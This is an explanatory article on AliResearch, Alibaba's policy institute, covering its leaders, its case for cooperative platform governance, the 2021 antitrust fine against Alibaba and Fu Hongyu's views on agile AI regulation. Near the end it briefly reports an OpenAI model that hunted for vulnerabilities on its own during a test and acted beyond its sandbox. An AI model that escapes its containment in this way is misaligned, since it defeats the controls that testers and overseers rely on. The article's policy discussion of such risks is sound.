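# AliResearch, Alibaba's policy institute, and the people who lead its work on AI governance

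## What is AliResearch, and who has led it?

AliResearch (阿里研究院) is the in-house policy research institute of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company behind the Taobao and Tmall shopping sites, a large cloud computing business and the Qwen family of AI models. Its researchers study the digital economy and the rules governments write for it. Gao Hongbing (高红冰), an Alibaba vice-president, was president of the institute by April 2017 and still held the post in January 2019. It is unclear who has been president since. Fu Hongyu (傅宏宇), who now speaks to the press about AI, directs the AI Governance Center, one of the institute's several units.

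The institute goes by several names in English. In his conference slides *Better Measurement of Internet Consumption Upgrade*, Cheng (2017) gave his affiliation as "Alibaba Research Institute" and credited his figures to "AliResearch", which is the same body. The names "Ali Research Institute" and "AliResearch Institute" also appear.

AliResearch's history is usually dated from April 2007, but the evidence for that date is thin. It comes from Knoema's *Ali Research Institute*, an undated profile on a third-party data site that reads like the institute's own publicity. The profile calls the institute a "think tank platform" for "DT times". DT stands for data technology, a slogan of Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, for the era that was supposed to follow information technology. The profile also places the institute in a movement of scholars who study the internet economy together with the people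 in it, including online merchants, service providers and users, the same groups that were customers of Alibaba's marketplaces.

Cheng's slides for a talk on measuring the economy give an idea of the work. He proposed that online sales offer a new way to observe private consumption, and cited figures from Alibaba's retail business: 10 million merchants, 493 million monthly mobile users, and about 3 trillion yuan in goods sold, which he compared to Walmart's annual sales. Few outside economists could have assembled these figures, but they came from Alibaba and described its own business.

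AliResearch produced some work for an international audience, including a study of e-commerce and trade with a foreword by Yi Xiaozhun, then a deputy director-general of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Yi wrote that most global trade rules date from the last century, that a number of WTO members wanted to do more to update them, and that the study's facts and analysis could contribute a lot to the discussions in Geneva.

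AliResearch has had at least four centres. Fu directs two of them, the AI Governance Center and the Data Economy Center, and dated evidence for both comes from 2025 and 2026. The evidence for the other two is harder to date. World Economic Forum's *Aileen Wang*, an undated biography, describes her as a deputy director of the Strategic Research Center who works in Beijing and handles cooperation with international organisations and research institutions. She previously interpreted and forecast Chinese fiscal and monetary policy for investors at Thomson Reuters. The Org's *李颖*, an entry on a public site of organisation charts, lists a deputy director of an industrial research centre. Either centre may since have closed or changed its name.

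AliResearch belongs to the Alibaba group and is not independent, though it is called a think tank. Chan (2019), in *The 4th New Economy Think Tank Summit*, called it "the research arm of Alibaba", and its president at the time was also a vice-president of the group. AliResearch held the summit, which Chan attended, and most of the speakers Chan named came from Alibaba, including its chief machine intelligence scientist and a vice-president of DingTalk, its workplace app. One speaker from outside Alibaba was Ma Mingjie, head of the innovation research department at the Development Research Center of the State Council, which advises China's cabinet.

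### Three other Alibaba institutes

Alibaba has started several research bodies with grand names, and it is easy to credit one with the work of another.

DAMO Academy (达摩院) does scientific and engineering research, which doesn't show what Alibaba's policy staff think about regulation. Its name stands for "Academy for Discovery, Adventure, Momentum and Outlook". When Alibaba announced the academy, it expected to invest more than $15 billion in research and development over three years. It planned to begin with seven laboratories in China, the United States, Russia, Israel and Singapore, working on subjects such as data intelligence, financial technology and quantum computing. Alibaba's chief technology officer, Jeff Zhang, was the academy's first head.

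Luohan Academy is easier to confuse with AliResearch because their subjects are closer. It opened in Hangzhou on 26 June 2018. According to the World Economic Forum's *Long Chen*, Alibaba initiated it as an open research institute, and well-known social scientists, including seven Nobel laureates in economics, launched it and made up its academic committee. It has supported research on privacy and data governance, how to measure the new economy, and the future of finance. Its research on privacy and data governance overlaps with the work of AliResearch's Data Economy Center. But Luohan set out to bring together leading academics from around the world to study long-term questions about digital technology and society, while AliResearch employs policy researchers who track particular rules.

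Luohan's president, Chen Long, resigned from Alibaba at the end of September 2023, according to a source at the academy cited by Qian (2023), in *[Exclusive] Alibaba Think Tank Head Quits Internet Giant, Source Says*. The source expected him to continue overseeing the Luohan Institute of Digital Economy, a separate body. Alibaba denied that it would close the academy but said that the academy's team and priorities would change. Some headlines described Chen as Alibaba's "think tank head", but he did not head AliResearch.

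The newest of the three is the AI Future Research Institute (AI未来研究院), whose Chinese name ends in the same three characters as AliResearch's. It works on frontier AI technology. Alibaba put Zhou Jingren (周靖人), who had led the development of the Qwen models, in charge of setting it up when it made him chief scientist on 8 June 2026. Rumours that Zhou had resigned followed within days, and Alibaba called them pure fabrication on 14 June, as 林 (2026) reported in *阿里巴巴首席科学家周靖人离职*. Zhou was still appearing in public as chief scientist on 10 September. One commentator, 正见TrueView (2026), in *周靖人走下主舞台*, saw the new title as a promotion in name only that took him away from running the model teams. His appointment did not change who leads AliResearch.

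### Gao Hongbing and the presidency

AliResearch's heads are hard to list from English sources because "director" can translate two Chinese titles. One is 院长, the head of the whole institute, also translated as "president" or "dean". The other is 主任, the head of a centre. Gao, as "Director of AliResearch", and Fu, as "Director of the AI Governance Center", therefore held posts of quite different rank.

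The earliest dated record of a head of AliResearch is from 24 April 2017, ten years after the institute was supposedly founded. That day, Gao spoke in Geneva at the E-Commerce Week of UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development. *Inclusive Growth and E-commerce* (Gao, 2017) gives his titles as "Vice President of Alibaba Group & Director of AliResearch". He may have taken over well before then, and who led the institute in its first years has not been established.

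Gao worked in policy before he joined Alibaba. UNIDO's *Gao Hongbing*, a speaker biography from the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, credits him with extensive experience in drafting "informatization development strategies, internet regulations and policies", but does not name the documents he worked on. Informatization (信息化) is the Chinese government's term for the spread of computers and networks through the economy and the state. Before joining Alibaba, Gao also sat on policy and strategy councils at other companies, including the telecoms equipment maker Huawei, the search company Baidu, and Tencent, which owns WeChat and is one of Alibaba's main rivals.

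He also held academic posts, including one at the Zhejiang Provincial Party School, in Alibaba's home province, and another at the China Executive Leadership Academy in Pudong, Shanghai. Both schools train Communist Party and government officials. Alibaba had thus put its policy research under someone who had helped to draft internet rules, advised its competitors, and taught the kind of officials who would apply such rules.

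As president, Gao also made the company's case abroad. He opened his Geneva talk by saying that global growth was 3.1% in 2016, compared with 4–5% before the financial crisis, and that at least 40% of small firms' demand for credit was unmet. He also noted that women owned only 20% of firms with yearly revenue above $1 million. His proposed remedy, which appeared in the talk's title, was e-commerce on the Chinese model. The institute's reports on how to regulate online platforms also came out while Gao was president.

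The last dated record of Gao in the post is Chan's account of the summit, from 9 January 2019, which again lists him as vice-president and director. UNIDO's biography calls him president of AliResearch in the present tense, but it is undated, so it cannot show that he stayed beyond then. Nearly eight years have passed since Chan's account. Gao may have stayed for much of that time or left soon afterwards, and neither a departure date nor a successor's name is established. The evidence is therefore not enough to describe Gao as the current president or to conclude that the post is vacant.

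### Fu Hongyu and the AI Governance Center

Fu's position is much better documented. *Fu Hongyu*, a University of Hong Kong biography from September 2025, lists him as director of both the AI Governance Center and the Data Economy Center, responsible for research on AI governance and on data regulation and policy. He is also head researcher of Alibaba's Science and Technology Ethics Committee. The more exact Chinese version of that title describes him as leader of the committee's research group, which is a different role from chairing the committee.

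Outside the company, Fu is an adjunct associate professor of public administration at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China and a researcher at Tsinghua University's Center for Industrial Development and Environmental Governance. HKU also credits him with running major projects of the National Social Science Fund, which distributes state research money. His reports include *AI Security as A Global Public Good* and *Generative AI Development and Governance*. His journal articles cover topics such as AI impact assessment, the transparency of AI systems, and "agile" regulation of algorithms, in which regulators adjust rules often as the technology changes. He also co-wrote the expert draft of China's AI Law, a proposed statute without legal force. His publications resemble those of an academic lawyer or public policy scholar, but he wrote them while working on policy for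 a company that the rules would bind.

In July 2026 Fu was in Chengdu for the Digital Week of APEC, the forum of Asia-Pacific economies, and gave interviews to a group of reporters. In *阿里研究院人工智能治理中心主任傅宏宇*, an article for the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, 蔡 (2026) introduced him by his two directorships and his ethics committee role. The questions ranged from how countries in the region should coordinate AI rules to the price war among Chinese model developers. Fu supported agile governance and open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. He also discussed industrial strategy, suggesting that Chengdu could build on its data in digital culture and its supply of computing power and electricity.

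A centre director probably fields such questions because of his expertise. He works on AI rules, and his other centre covers the meeting's theme, data as a source of growth. Alibaba's priorities have also moved towards his subject. In September 2023 its new chief executive, Wu Yongming, told employees that the group would concentrate on users and AI, as Qian reported. In March 2026 Alibaba gathered five AI units into a single business group directly under Wu. Reporters covering Alibaba and regulation now ask about AI models, whereas in Gao's day they would have asked about online shops.

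None of this shows that Fu is the president of AliResearch. Neither HKU nor 蔡 mentioned that title, which would have been the first to mention if he had held it in September 2025 or July 2026.

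## What did AliResearch argue about regulating online platforms?

Under Gao Hongbing, AliResearch argued that large online platforms were good for the economy and that government could not regulate them well on its own. It wanted government, platforms and users to share the work of making and enforcing rules, which it called cooperative governance. In April 2021, China's market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for how it treated merchants on its shopping sites. The case showed that a company that helps enforce the rules may also break them, which is a weakness of cooperative governance.

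Gao's known statements from 2017 are more about growth than regulation. In January 2017 AliResearch announced that platforms would come to dominate the economy in place of corporations, and Gao spoke of "a great transformation", as Fan (2017) reported in *Digital platforms herald new era in commerce*. The institute predicted that most commerce would take place on digital platforms by 2020. This was too optimistic, at least for retail, since online sales made up 26% of Chinese retail in 2019, according to a later report that AliResearch helped to write. The forecast helps to explain the institute's interest in rules. AliResearch described platforms as the infrastructure of commerce, providing data, payment, logistics and a place to trade, and a company in that position makes rules for a good part of the economy.

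### Three issues of cooperative governance

AliResearch set out its position in a report with the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte. In *The Monopoly and Governance of the Platform Economy in the Digital Era*, Zhang and Yu (2021) date the report to 2017. Deloitte's English summary, *Three Issues of Platform Economics' Cooperative Governance*, covers consumer protection, tax and competition.

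On consumer protection, the partners argued that online trade carries new risks because it is global and virtual and has no central manager. It also changes quickly, produces masses of data and cuts across regions and industries. They thought traditional governance would adapt badly to these conditions, and proposed governance through platforms as a better fit.

On tax, they wanted the same rules online and offline, support for small firms, and eventually a simpler, more flexible system. According to the summary, platforms will bring China 77–110 trillion yuan in tax revenue by 2030. That is almost certainly a mistake, since China's entire GDP in 2019 was about 99 trillion yuan. Zhang and Yu cite the same report for the prediction that the platform economy itself would exceed 100 trillion yuan in 2030.

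The argument about competition mattered most for Alibaba. A platform becomes more useful as more people join it, and each extra user costs little to serve, so AliResearch and Deloitte argued that a larger platform tends to allocate resources more efficiently. Large size would then be poor evidence of harm. They also noted that a platform serves two or more groups at once, such as merchants and shoppers, and its terms for one group affect the other. For example, a shopping site may charge shoppers nothing and earn its money from merchants, so the price to shoppers is a poor measure of its market power. They concluded that antitrust needed a new kind of economic analysis and new boundaries between legal and illegal business arrangements.

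### What platforms can see and enforce

AliResearch argued that government should share regulatory power with platforms, partly because platforms record what merchants sell and how buyers respond, while government has no direct access to most of these data. Zhang and Yu of Shanghai International Studies University, who are much more worried about monopoly than AliResearch was, agree on this point. They write that platforms already do the daily work of supervising online activity, blocking illegal information and protecting users' data.

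Platforms can also act on what they see. Taobao's rules, as revised in October 2016, had 82 sections and covered everything from a user's registration to the completion of a sale. Taobao could deduct points from a merchant, limit its trading or block its shop. Alibaba's retail sites had some 10 million merchants, too many for any regulator to open a case against each one that misbehaved.

If platforms already write and enforce rules faster than government can, it seems wasteful for government to duplicate the work, and sensible to give platforms a recognised part in it. Deloitte's summary does not assign each duty, but its three issues suggest that platforms would handle much of the daily protection of consumers, while the state would still legislate, tax and decide what counts as unfair competition. *Platform governance not sole responsibility of government*, a 2024 opinion article in China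 Daily, proposes a similar division, in which public authorities would regulate platforms, merchants and consumers through law, and platforms would take on some governance of their own ecosystems.

Several Chinese scholars accept the argument about information but distrust the conclusion. In *网络平台的公共性及其实现*, the legal scholar Liu Quan writes that platforms hold "private power" over their users. Liu thinks this power makes up for the limits of state regulation but is easy to abuse. Liu wants platforms to meet basic standards of fairness when they make rules, and courts to review abuses. Sun Jin and Cai Qianmeng (2023), in *公平竞争原则下数字平台治理的规则补正*, warn that the boundary between a platform's two roles is blurred, and call for corrections to both platforms' internal rules and competition law.

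Zou Gan (2021), in *产品质量、平台治理与政府监管研究*, modelled how strictly a platform would police low-quality sellers, both as a monopoly and with a few competitors. In the model, the platform was usually less strict than would be best for society. The shortfall grew when network effects were stronger and when good and bad products differed more in quality, so Zou concluded that government should supervise more strictly in those conditions. The model does not measure what Taobao did, but it treats network effects as a reason for more supervision, whereas AliResearch gave them as its reason for tolerating large platforms.

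AliResearch was probably right that regulators needed the platforms' help. That is a good reason to give platforms duties, but it does not show that they will perform those duties well or apply the rules to themselves.

### The report with Bain and Baidu

AliResearch made a more commercial case for platforms in a report with the consulting firm Bain and a research centre at Baidu. In *How the platform business model is powering China's digital economy*, Li, Ding and Zhang describe what they call China's "unique platform business model". Zhang Qingchun directed AliResearch's Digital Business Research Center, and the Chinese edition lists An Xiaopeng, a vice-president of the institute, on the steering committee. The report is undated but almost certainly comes from early 2021, because it refers to 2020 as last year. It mentions antitrust guidelines for platforms only as a draft, though the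 government issued the final version at the beginning of 2021.

Li and colleagues write that Chinese platforms serve other companies by bringing together scattered suppliers and customers, putting data to use, supplying technology and helping to run operations. They attribute this model's success to government investment in digital infrastructure, consumers who readily adopt digital services, small companies that need outside help, and platforms large enough to provide it. They draw comparisons mainly with the United States.

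| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Internet users, early 2020 | 850 million | 310 million |
| Online share of retail sales, 2019 | 26% | 11% |
| Smartphone users who pay by mobile, 2019 | 81% | 29% |
| Market share of the five largest retailers, 2019 | 8% | over 40% |
| Spending on information and communication technology as a share of GDP, 2019 | 1.8% | 4.1% |

The low figures are also part of the argument, because a platform has more to offer companies when retail is fragmented and they spend little on technology.

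Most of these national figures come from outside sources, including China's National Bureau of Statistics and the market research firms IDC, eMarketer and Euromonitor. The success stories have weaker support, and are closer to customer testimonials than to evidence of what platforms do for a typical company. The snack company Bestore reportedly halved its supply-chain response time with Alibaba's help. L'Oréal combined Alibaba's data on browsing, purchases and payments with its own, and reported click-through rates 50–100% above the industry average. The partners drew on Alibaba's and Baidu's own case libraries, and the Chinese edition lists Bestore and L'Oréal among the companies that helped write the cases. That edition also carries a notice that Bain did not independently verify the financial information it obtained and could not guarantee its accuracy or completeness.

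Li and colleagues give even weaker support for their claim that Chinese consumers are relatively tolerant of sharing their data. The Chinese edition cites a 2018 survey by the computer company Dell, in which 97% of young respondents around the world said that technological literacy was important. That figure doesn't measure how Chinese people feel about sharing data. The economist Huang gave a less flattering explanation in November 2021, in *Presentation of PKU's half-year research on China's "platform economy"*. Huang listed "low protection of rights" among the advantages of Chinese platforms, because weak protection of individual rights and privacy had made innovation easier, though it had also caused problems. Consumers may tolerate data collection because the law gives them little choice.

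The partners found that Chinese and European regulatory policy shared three aims: to define platforms' responsibilities, keep competition fair and protect users. The Chinese summary advises companies and platforms to accept supervision willingly, under the government's leadership, and to demand more of themselves. The matching English passage encourages them to seize their opportunity in a growing digital economy. In the personal remarks that open the report, Ding, a Bain partner, welcomed the new antitrust policy as a way to prevent risks, while Zhang, for AliResearch, wrote about recovery from Covid-19 and how companies could use platforms to grow. The Chinese edition doesn't mention that the regulator was investigating Alibaba.

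### The 2021 decision against Alibaba

The investigation concerned a practice that Chinese merchants call "choose one of two" (二选一), in which a platform forbids merchants to sell on rival sites. The dispute was already public in 2019, according to TechNode's *What is forced exclusivity and why did it get Alibaba fined* (2021). In June, the appliance maker Galanz accused Tmall of removing its products from search results because Galanz would not leave Pinduoduo, a competing platform. In October, Alibaba's head of public relations, Wang Shuai, called forced exclusivity "a non-issue". The next month, the market regulator reminded more than 20 e-commerce companies that the practice was illegal.

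Government policy became stricter a year later. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) published draft antitrust guidelines for platforms in November 2020. At the Central Economic Work Conference in December, China's leaders put action against monopolies and "disorderly capital expansion" near the top of their economic priorities for 2021. SAMR opened its investigation of Alibaba at the end of 2020, presented its objections on 6 April 2021 and announced its decision four days later. Alibaba had waived its rights to comment, defend itself and have a hearing, according to Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba*.

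In decision no. 28 of 2021, SAMR found that Alibaba had abused a dominant position in the Chinese market for online retail platform services. Since 2015 Alibaba had forbidden merchants to open shops or join promotions on competing platforms, and had used its market power and technical means to enforce the ban. In its announcement, which TMTPost published in English, SAMR said the practice restricted competition, hampered innovation, and harmed merchants and buyers. SAMR applied Article 17(4) of the Anti-Monopoly Law, which prohibits a dominant company from making its trading partners deal only with it "without any justifiable causes".

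The fine was 18.228 billion yuan, or 4% of Alibaba's 2019 sales in China (455.712 billion yuan), according to the text of the decision quoted in Pekingnology's *Beijing's anti-monopoly findings on Alibaba*. The lawyer 解 (2021) noted in *182亿反垄断处罚决定抢先看* that this was a record for Chinese antitrust and three times the penalty that the American chip company Qualcomm received in 2015.

The decision is a useful test of what AliResearch and Deloitte had said about competition law. They had some reason to think the old methods suited platforms badly. In 2014 China's Supreme People's Court rejected a claim by the software company Qihoo that Tencent had abused its dominance in instant messaging, because the evidence did not prove that Tencent was dominant. But SAMR handled the Alibaba case under the existing law, with some adjustment for platforms and without having to wait for a new theory of antitrust.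 According to 解, it followed the usual steps of defining the market, establishing dominance, identifying the abuse and assessing its effects on competition. When it defined the market, it considered how merchants and consumers on a platform affect each other.

The case raised a more serious problem for the idea of shared enforcement. A platform that can push a seller of counterfeits out of its search results can do the same to an honest merchant who also sells elsewhere, which is what Galanz said Tmall had done. The merchant's first place to complain is the company that imposed the penalty. Cooperative governance can't prevent this kind of abuse unless someone outside the platform checks how it uses its powers.

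SAMR let platforms keep those powers to enforce rules, but under state supervision. It told Alibaba to meet its responsibilities as a platform, tighten its internal controls, and protect merchants and consumers. It also required Alibaba to submit reports on its own compliance for three years, according to AAStocks' *阿里巴巴涉垄断判罚182亿人民币 占去年销售额4%*.

Alibaba said it sincerely accepted the penalty and would comply with it. It is unclear whether Gao or AliResearch commented publicly, and the company's statement does not necessarily reflect the institute's view.

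### Size and conduct

SAMR later punished other companies. In October 2021 it fined the food delivery company Meituan 3.442 billion yuan, 3% of its previous year's sales, for similar conduct. In its *中国反垄断执法年度报告（2021）*, 国家反垄断局 (the State Anti-Monopoly Bureau) said it had dealt with "choose one of two" cases promptly, though by SAMR's own account Alibaba had engaged in the practice since 2015.

Three researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, funded by state research grants, took a position that partly supports AliResearch. In *中国互联网平台的反垄断监管*, which uses data up to May 2022, Chen Hongmin, Chen Zhihong and Yang Yunpeng proposed that regulators be lenient about a platform's size and strict about its conduct. They gave the hypothetical example of ten ride-hailing apps, each with a tenth of the cars. At rush hour a passenger would wait five minutes on one app, give up and try another, and would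 be better off with a single app that had most of the cars. The researchers held this view even though the four largest platforms had 80–90% of the online retail market in 2020.

So far this is close to what AliResearch and Deloitte had written in 2017, but Chen and colleagues also argued that large platforms have unusually wide scope for abuse. Exclusivity requirements keep merchants from using several platforms at once, which strengthens the dominant one. A platform can also use its users and data to enter an unrelated business, such as moving from shopping into finance, where ordinary competitors cannot match it. They suggested limiting platforms' sales of their own products and their use of data about users' behaviour. They would even accept temporarily stricter limits on size if regulators had no effective way to control platforms' conduct.

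Huang, who presented the findings of a Peking University task force, was less worried about monopoly. The task force preferred to ask whether new companies could enter a market cheaply, and thought monopoly might not be a prominent problem among Chinese platforms. It warned against "campaign-style supervision", meaning sudden bursts of enforcement, but wanted regulators to focus on platforms' behaviour.

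Both groups shared AliResearch's tolerance of large platforms, so its view has more support than the fine alone would suggest. But they were right to judge a platform's conduct separately from its size. Merchants want to join a large platform because it is efficient, but that efficiency doesn't justify the platform forbidding them to sell elsewhere.

Xia Jiechang and Yang Haowen (2023) wrote in *平台经济：我国经济行稳致远的重要力量* that a special rectification campaign of nearly two years had given way to routine supervision. They called for the government to support platforms' development as well as regulate them.

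## How does AliResearch think AI should be regulated?

Fu Hongyu wants regulators to set clear limits and revise the detailed rules often, an approach known as agile governance. He thinks they should look beyond AI models to the services that companies build on them. He also favours open-weight models because he believes they help small companies compete. Agile governance suits products that a company can correct after launch, but it works much less well for open-weight models, because nobody can take them back once people have downloaded them.

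### China's rules on AI

The Chinese rules that AliResearch responds to apply mostly to services. The most important are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. They cover companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, but exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A provider whose service could sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities.

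Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026. Its new article on AI supports research and calls for better ethical rules and risk monitoring.

A national standard adds some detail on safety. Its final version, which the Georgetown University research centre CSET translated as *Cybersecurity Technology*, calls for developers to set up procedures that keep personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless they have permission. CSET thought it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures were, because Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

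Official guidance changes faster than the law. In September 2024, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued its first general framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), which set out principles for a "people-centered" approach and for cooperation among the parties involved. Version 2.0 revised the classification of risks and covered newer technologies, according to Yao's *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (2026). The committee published version 3.0 in September 2026, again with updated risk categories, according to 徐's *从Agent到机器人，乌镇探讨AI治理中国方案* (2026). Three versions in two years is close to what Fu means by agile governance, though the frameworks don't have the force of law.

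Companies have also made voluntary promises. In July 2025 a group of Chinese research institutes released safety commitments that expanded an industry pledge from the previous December, according to IT之家 (2025), in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*. The new version also covers the risks of the most advanced models, and its organisers planned to follow up through disclosure and testing.

### Agile governance

Fu set out the theory in an article about algorithms in general in January 2023, before the interim measures existed. In *应对不确定性挑战*, Jia, Zhao and Fu (2023) present agile governance as a third way between tolerant self-regulation by companies and conventional supervision by the state. They argue that neither works well under uncertainty and name three problems: collective ignorance, fuzzy objectives and "relationship dependence". To address these, they propose collective learning, peer review and repeated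 adjustment based on feedback.

Their three cases illustrate these terms. The first is "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for deepfakes and similar content. When such a technology is new, regulators and developers have little idea what harm it will do, so they have to learn together. The second is software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime. A score can be equally accurate for two groups and still flag more innocent people in one of them, so regulators have to decide which kind of fairness they want. The third is responsibility for what recommendation algorithms show people. A feed depends on the company that ranks the items, the people who produce them and the readers whose clicks influence the ranking, so it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

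Fu did not invent the phrase "agile governance". A Chinese government expert committee listed it among its eight principles for responsible AI in 2019, and other scholars use it more loosely. 王松磊 (2025), in *迈向敏捷治理*, defines it by balance, flexible response, dynamic adjustment and cooperation, which is so broad that few regulators would reject it. Jia, Zhao and Fu's version is more useful because they specify which kinds of uncertainty should make regulators cautious about fixed rules.

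Agile governance keeps part of AliResearch's older argument about platforms, that companies know things the government doesn't. But it gives the state a larger role than the 2017 report with Deloitte did. In July 2026 Fu described China's approach as a mixture of top-down and bottom-up regulation, according to 蔡. Regulators draw clear lines that companies may not cross, and standards bodies quickly adopt the industry's best practices.

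Some harms happen too fast or last too long for this kind of adjustment. Hu Jie, a finance professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, told Xinhua (2026), in *中国经济面面观丨向善而行*, that many of AI's effects are irreversible. Zhong Junhao, secretary-general of Shanghai's AI industry association, said in the same programme that innovating first and regulating later no longer works, and that each technical step needs a matching step in governance. He gave the example of medicine, where Shanghai requires precise evaluation of the models behind surgical robots, allows quick adoption of widely useful tools that pose little danger to patients, and monitors them independently so that investigators can trace a fault. Regulators can still adjust the rules under this approach, but the strictest checks come before use, for the systems whose mistakes would be hardest to undo.

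### Regulating a service instead of a model

A rule for models sets out what the developer must do before release, such as testing whether the model gives dangerous instructions. A rule for services applies to whoever offers a product to users, and covers what the product can do and who is responsible for it. The same model may power a public chatbot, a hospital tool and a company's internal experiments, each with different risks.

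Zhang Wu, a security specialist at Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, described to Xu a case in which someone asks an AI assistant to buy coffee every Monday. The assistant has to contact a shop, use an account and pay. If its model makes something up, or a third-party tool contains malicious code, the assistant might spend money in ways the user never allowed.

Testing the model would make some of these errors less likely, but it couldn't protect against a bad tool that the user installs later. Ant's solution is to run the assistant in an isolated environment without the user's account credentials. When the assistant tries to pay, a separate gateway checks the request against the task, time and amount that the user authorised. The system also keeps a record for later inspection. A regulator could require such safeguards whatever model the assistant used, and could change the spending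 limits without anyone having to retrain the model.

These safeguards become harder to maintain when an assistant works across several companies' systems, because the companies need common ways to verify identity and permission and to divide responsibility. The law also separates models from services less clearly than the theory does. The interim measures apply to services, but companies comply mainly by filing their models with regulators, and the national standard extends to training data. Fu himself said that Chinese regulation goes beyond the model to the service, so it covers both.

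Yao sees a wider shift in the same direction, from rules for algorithms and foundation models towards rules for particular uses. Alibaba has also come to see public benefits in strict regulation, at least for payments. Its president of public affairs, Wen Jia, argued in November 2026 that people trust mobile payment because they trust the government's ability to regulate it, and that AI assistants will need similar trust.

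### The reports on AI

HKU credits Fu with three reports on AI but doesn't give their dates. *Sustainable Development and Governance of AI* is probably the white paper that Alibaba published in 2022, the year it set up its ethics committee.

*Generative AI Development and Governance* is probably a white paper that Alibaba and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a state body, launched in Beijing on 27 December 2023. According to 环球网's *阿里发布AIGC白皮书 AI发展要“防火墙+天花板”双管齐下* (2023), the white paper surveys the technology, public worries about it and how different countries govern it, and makes practical proposals. Its central idea was that several parties should govern AI together and adjust quickly, with a classification of risks that covers a system's whole life. Xue Hui, a member of Alibaba's ethics committee, said at the launch that no single company, university or institution could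 do this alone.

Xue also presented the benefits of AI, saying that doctors using Alibaba's technology had screened more than 20,000 people for pancreatic cancer and found 31 cases that earlier examinations had missed. Among the other speakers, Pan Enrong of Zhejiang University warned against blocking AI out of fear, while Zhang Mi of Fudan University worried that developers in a global race might put safety aside to get ahead.

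The title could also refer to a later report. In December 2024 the same two bodies published one on developing and governing large models, according to Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba has proposed a governance path for AI* (2024). Alibaba vice-president Qian Lei said at the time that the company was making the models themselves safer and adding protections around them.

The third report, *AI Security as A Global Public Good*, is the hardest to identify. Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't leave less for others and nobody can easily be shut out. A published method for making models safer is a fair example. Any developer can use it, which also gives each developer a reason to let someone else pay for the research. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) explores the idea by comparing AI safety with climate change, nuclear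 safety and global health. It has a similar title but different authors, so it doesn't show what Fu recommends.

### The draft by Tsinghua and Alibaba

The fullest statement of Alibaba's views on international rules is *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* (Gu, Liu and colleagues), a consultation draft written with Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. The draft almost certainly dates from the summer of 2024, because it mentions a United Nations resolution of July 2024 as past and a UN report due that September as still to come.

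AliResearch's part in the draft is uncertain. The two Alibaba authors, Gu Dengchen and Liu Ming, gave their affiliation as Alibaba Group, and the other two authors and both reviewers came from Tsinghua. The draft cites an article on American AI governance that Gu had published through AliResearch that January. This clearly links the draft to the institute, but it doesn't make the draft an AliResearch report or show that Fu agreed with all of it.

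Gu and colleagues name two main risks from advanced AI. The first is loss of control, when technical flaws lead a system to act in ways nobody intended. They think this danger is greatest where models that people don't fully understand act on the physical world, through self-driving cars or robots, and that the results could be catastrophic and impossible to trace. The second is misuse, especially by armed forces, terrorists and extremists. They also expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and complain that international institutions are fragmented and move more slowly than the technology.

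They divide the work among several parties:

| Party | Main role in the draft |
|---|---|
| Governments | Support basic research, education and talent; manage risk through flexible rules |
| Markets | Decide where computing power, data and other resources go |
| Companies | Develop principles, ethics committees and safety tools; share what they learn |
| Scientists | Explain the risks and give international bodies reliable advice |
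| United Nations | Provide a forum in which all countries and other interested parties can take part |

The case for giving companies a large role is that only people who develop and use generative AI can directly see its risks and what needs governing. AliResearch earlier made a weaker version of this argument about platforms. The argument is plausible for some technical faults, but users, outside researchers and people harmed by a system also see problems that its developer misses or would prefer not to publicise.

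The draft's most concrete proposal is a scientific panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews research for governments. Gu and colleagues also want countries to recognise each other's safety evaluations, share information about risks, and build common computing platforms, datasets and open-source communities. They favour market access without discrimination and the free movement of talent, capital and technology. The UN has since created a 40-member scientific panel, and its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026, according to Yao. There is no evidence that the draft influenced either.

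Its argument about timing is less convincing. Gu and colleagues warn against treating possible risks as if they had already arrived, because early regulation could discourage the industry. They conclude that failing to develop AI is the greatest danger. That is hard to reconcile with their warning about catastrophic loss of control, a risk that a government would want to address before it arrived. They mention experts' proposals for "red lines", such as a system beginning to deceive people, but leave it to future science to determine what the limits should be and how to enforce them.

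One argument for patience was that companies still made limited use of generative AI in their core work. This argument was reasonable in mid-2024. By November 2026, when 徐 reported from the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, companies were discussing how to control assistants that could place orders, make payments and operate other software.

### Fu's interview in July 2026

Fu told reporters in Chengdu on 25 July 2026 that he didn't want a single regulator imposing uniform rules on Asia-Pacific economies, which differ greatly in wealth and industry. He proposed that these economies first build basic capabilities and narrow the digital divide, then use standardised processes to coordinate their safety standards and infrastructure.

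This order makes sense for countries that have few people able to test an AI system, since a common standard would be of little use if they couldn't apply it. But it could also delay cooperation on dangers that cross borders immediately. The region can take more than one route. A week earlier, 潘 (2026) reported in *世界人工智能合作组织在上海成立，全球求解AI治理的“人机边界”* that the World AI Cooperation Organization had been founded. China had proposed it as a platform for developing countries in particular.

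On safety, Fu compared governance to fastening a seat belt in a speeding car. He wanted developers to build protection into every stage, from data to training to deployment, and to use public feedback. His comparison implies that the car should keep its speed, and he didn't identify any test result that should make a developer stop.

Reporters also asked about an OpenAI model that had looked for vulnerabilities on its own during a test. Fu said the model had acted beyond its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and that the incident exposed an imbalance between cyberattack and defence. He mainly proposed strengthening defence by using AI to protect infrastructure, and he thought Chinese open models were promising for this.

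Better defence would help against attacks by criminals or badly contained models, but it doesn't settle how the developer should have contained the test. Fu's call for safety at every stage could cover containment too, though 蔡 reports no specific duty that Fu would place on developers after such an incident.

### Open-weight models and small companies

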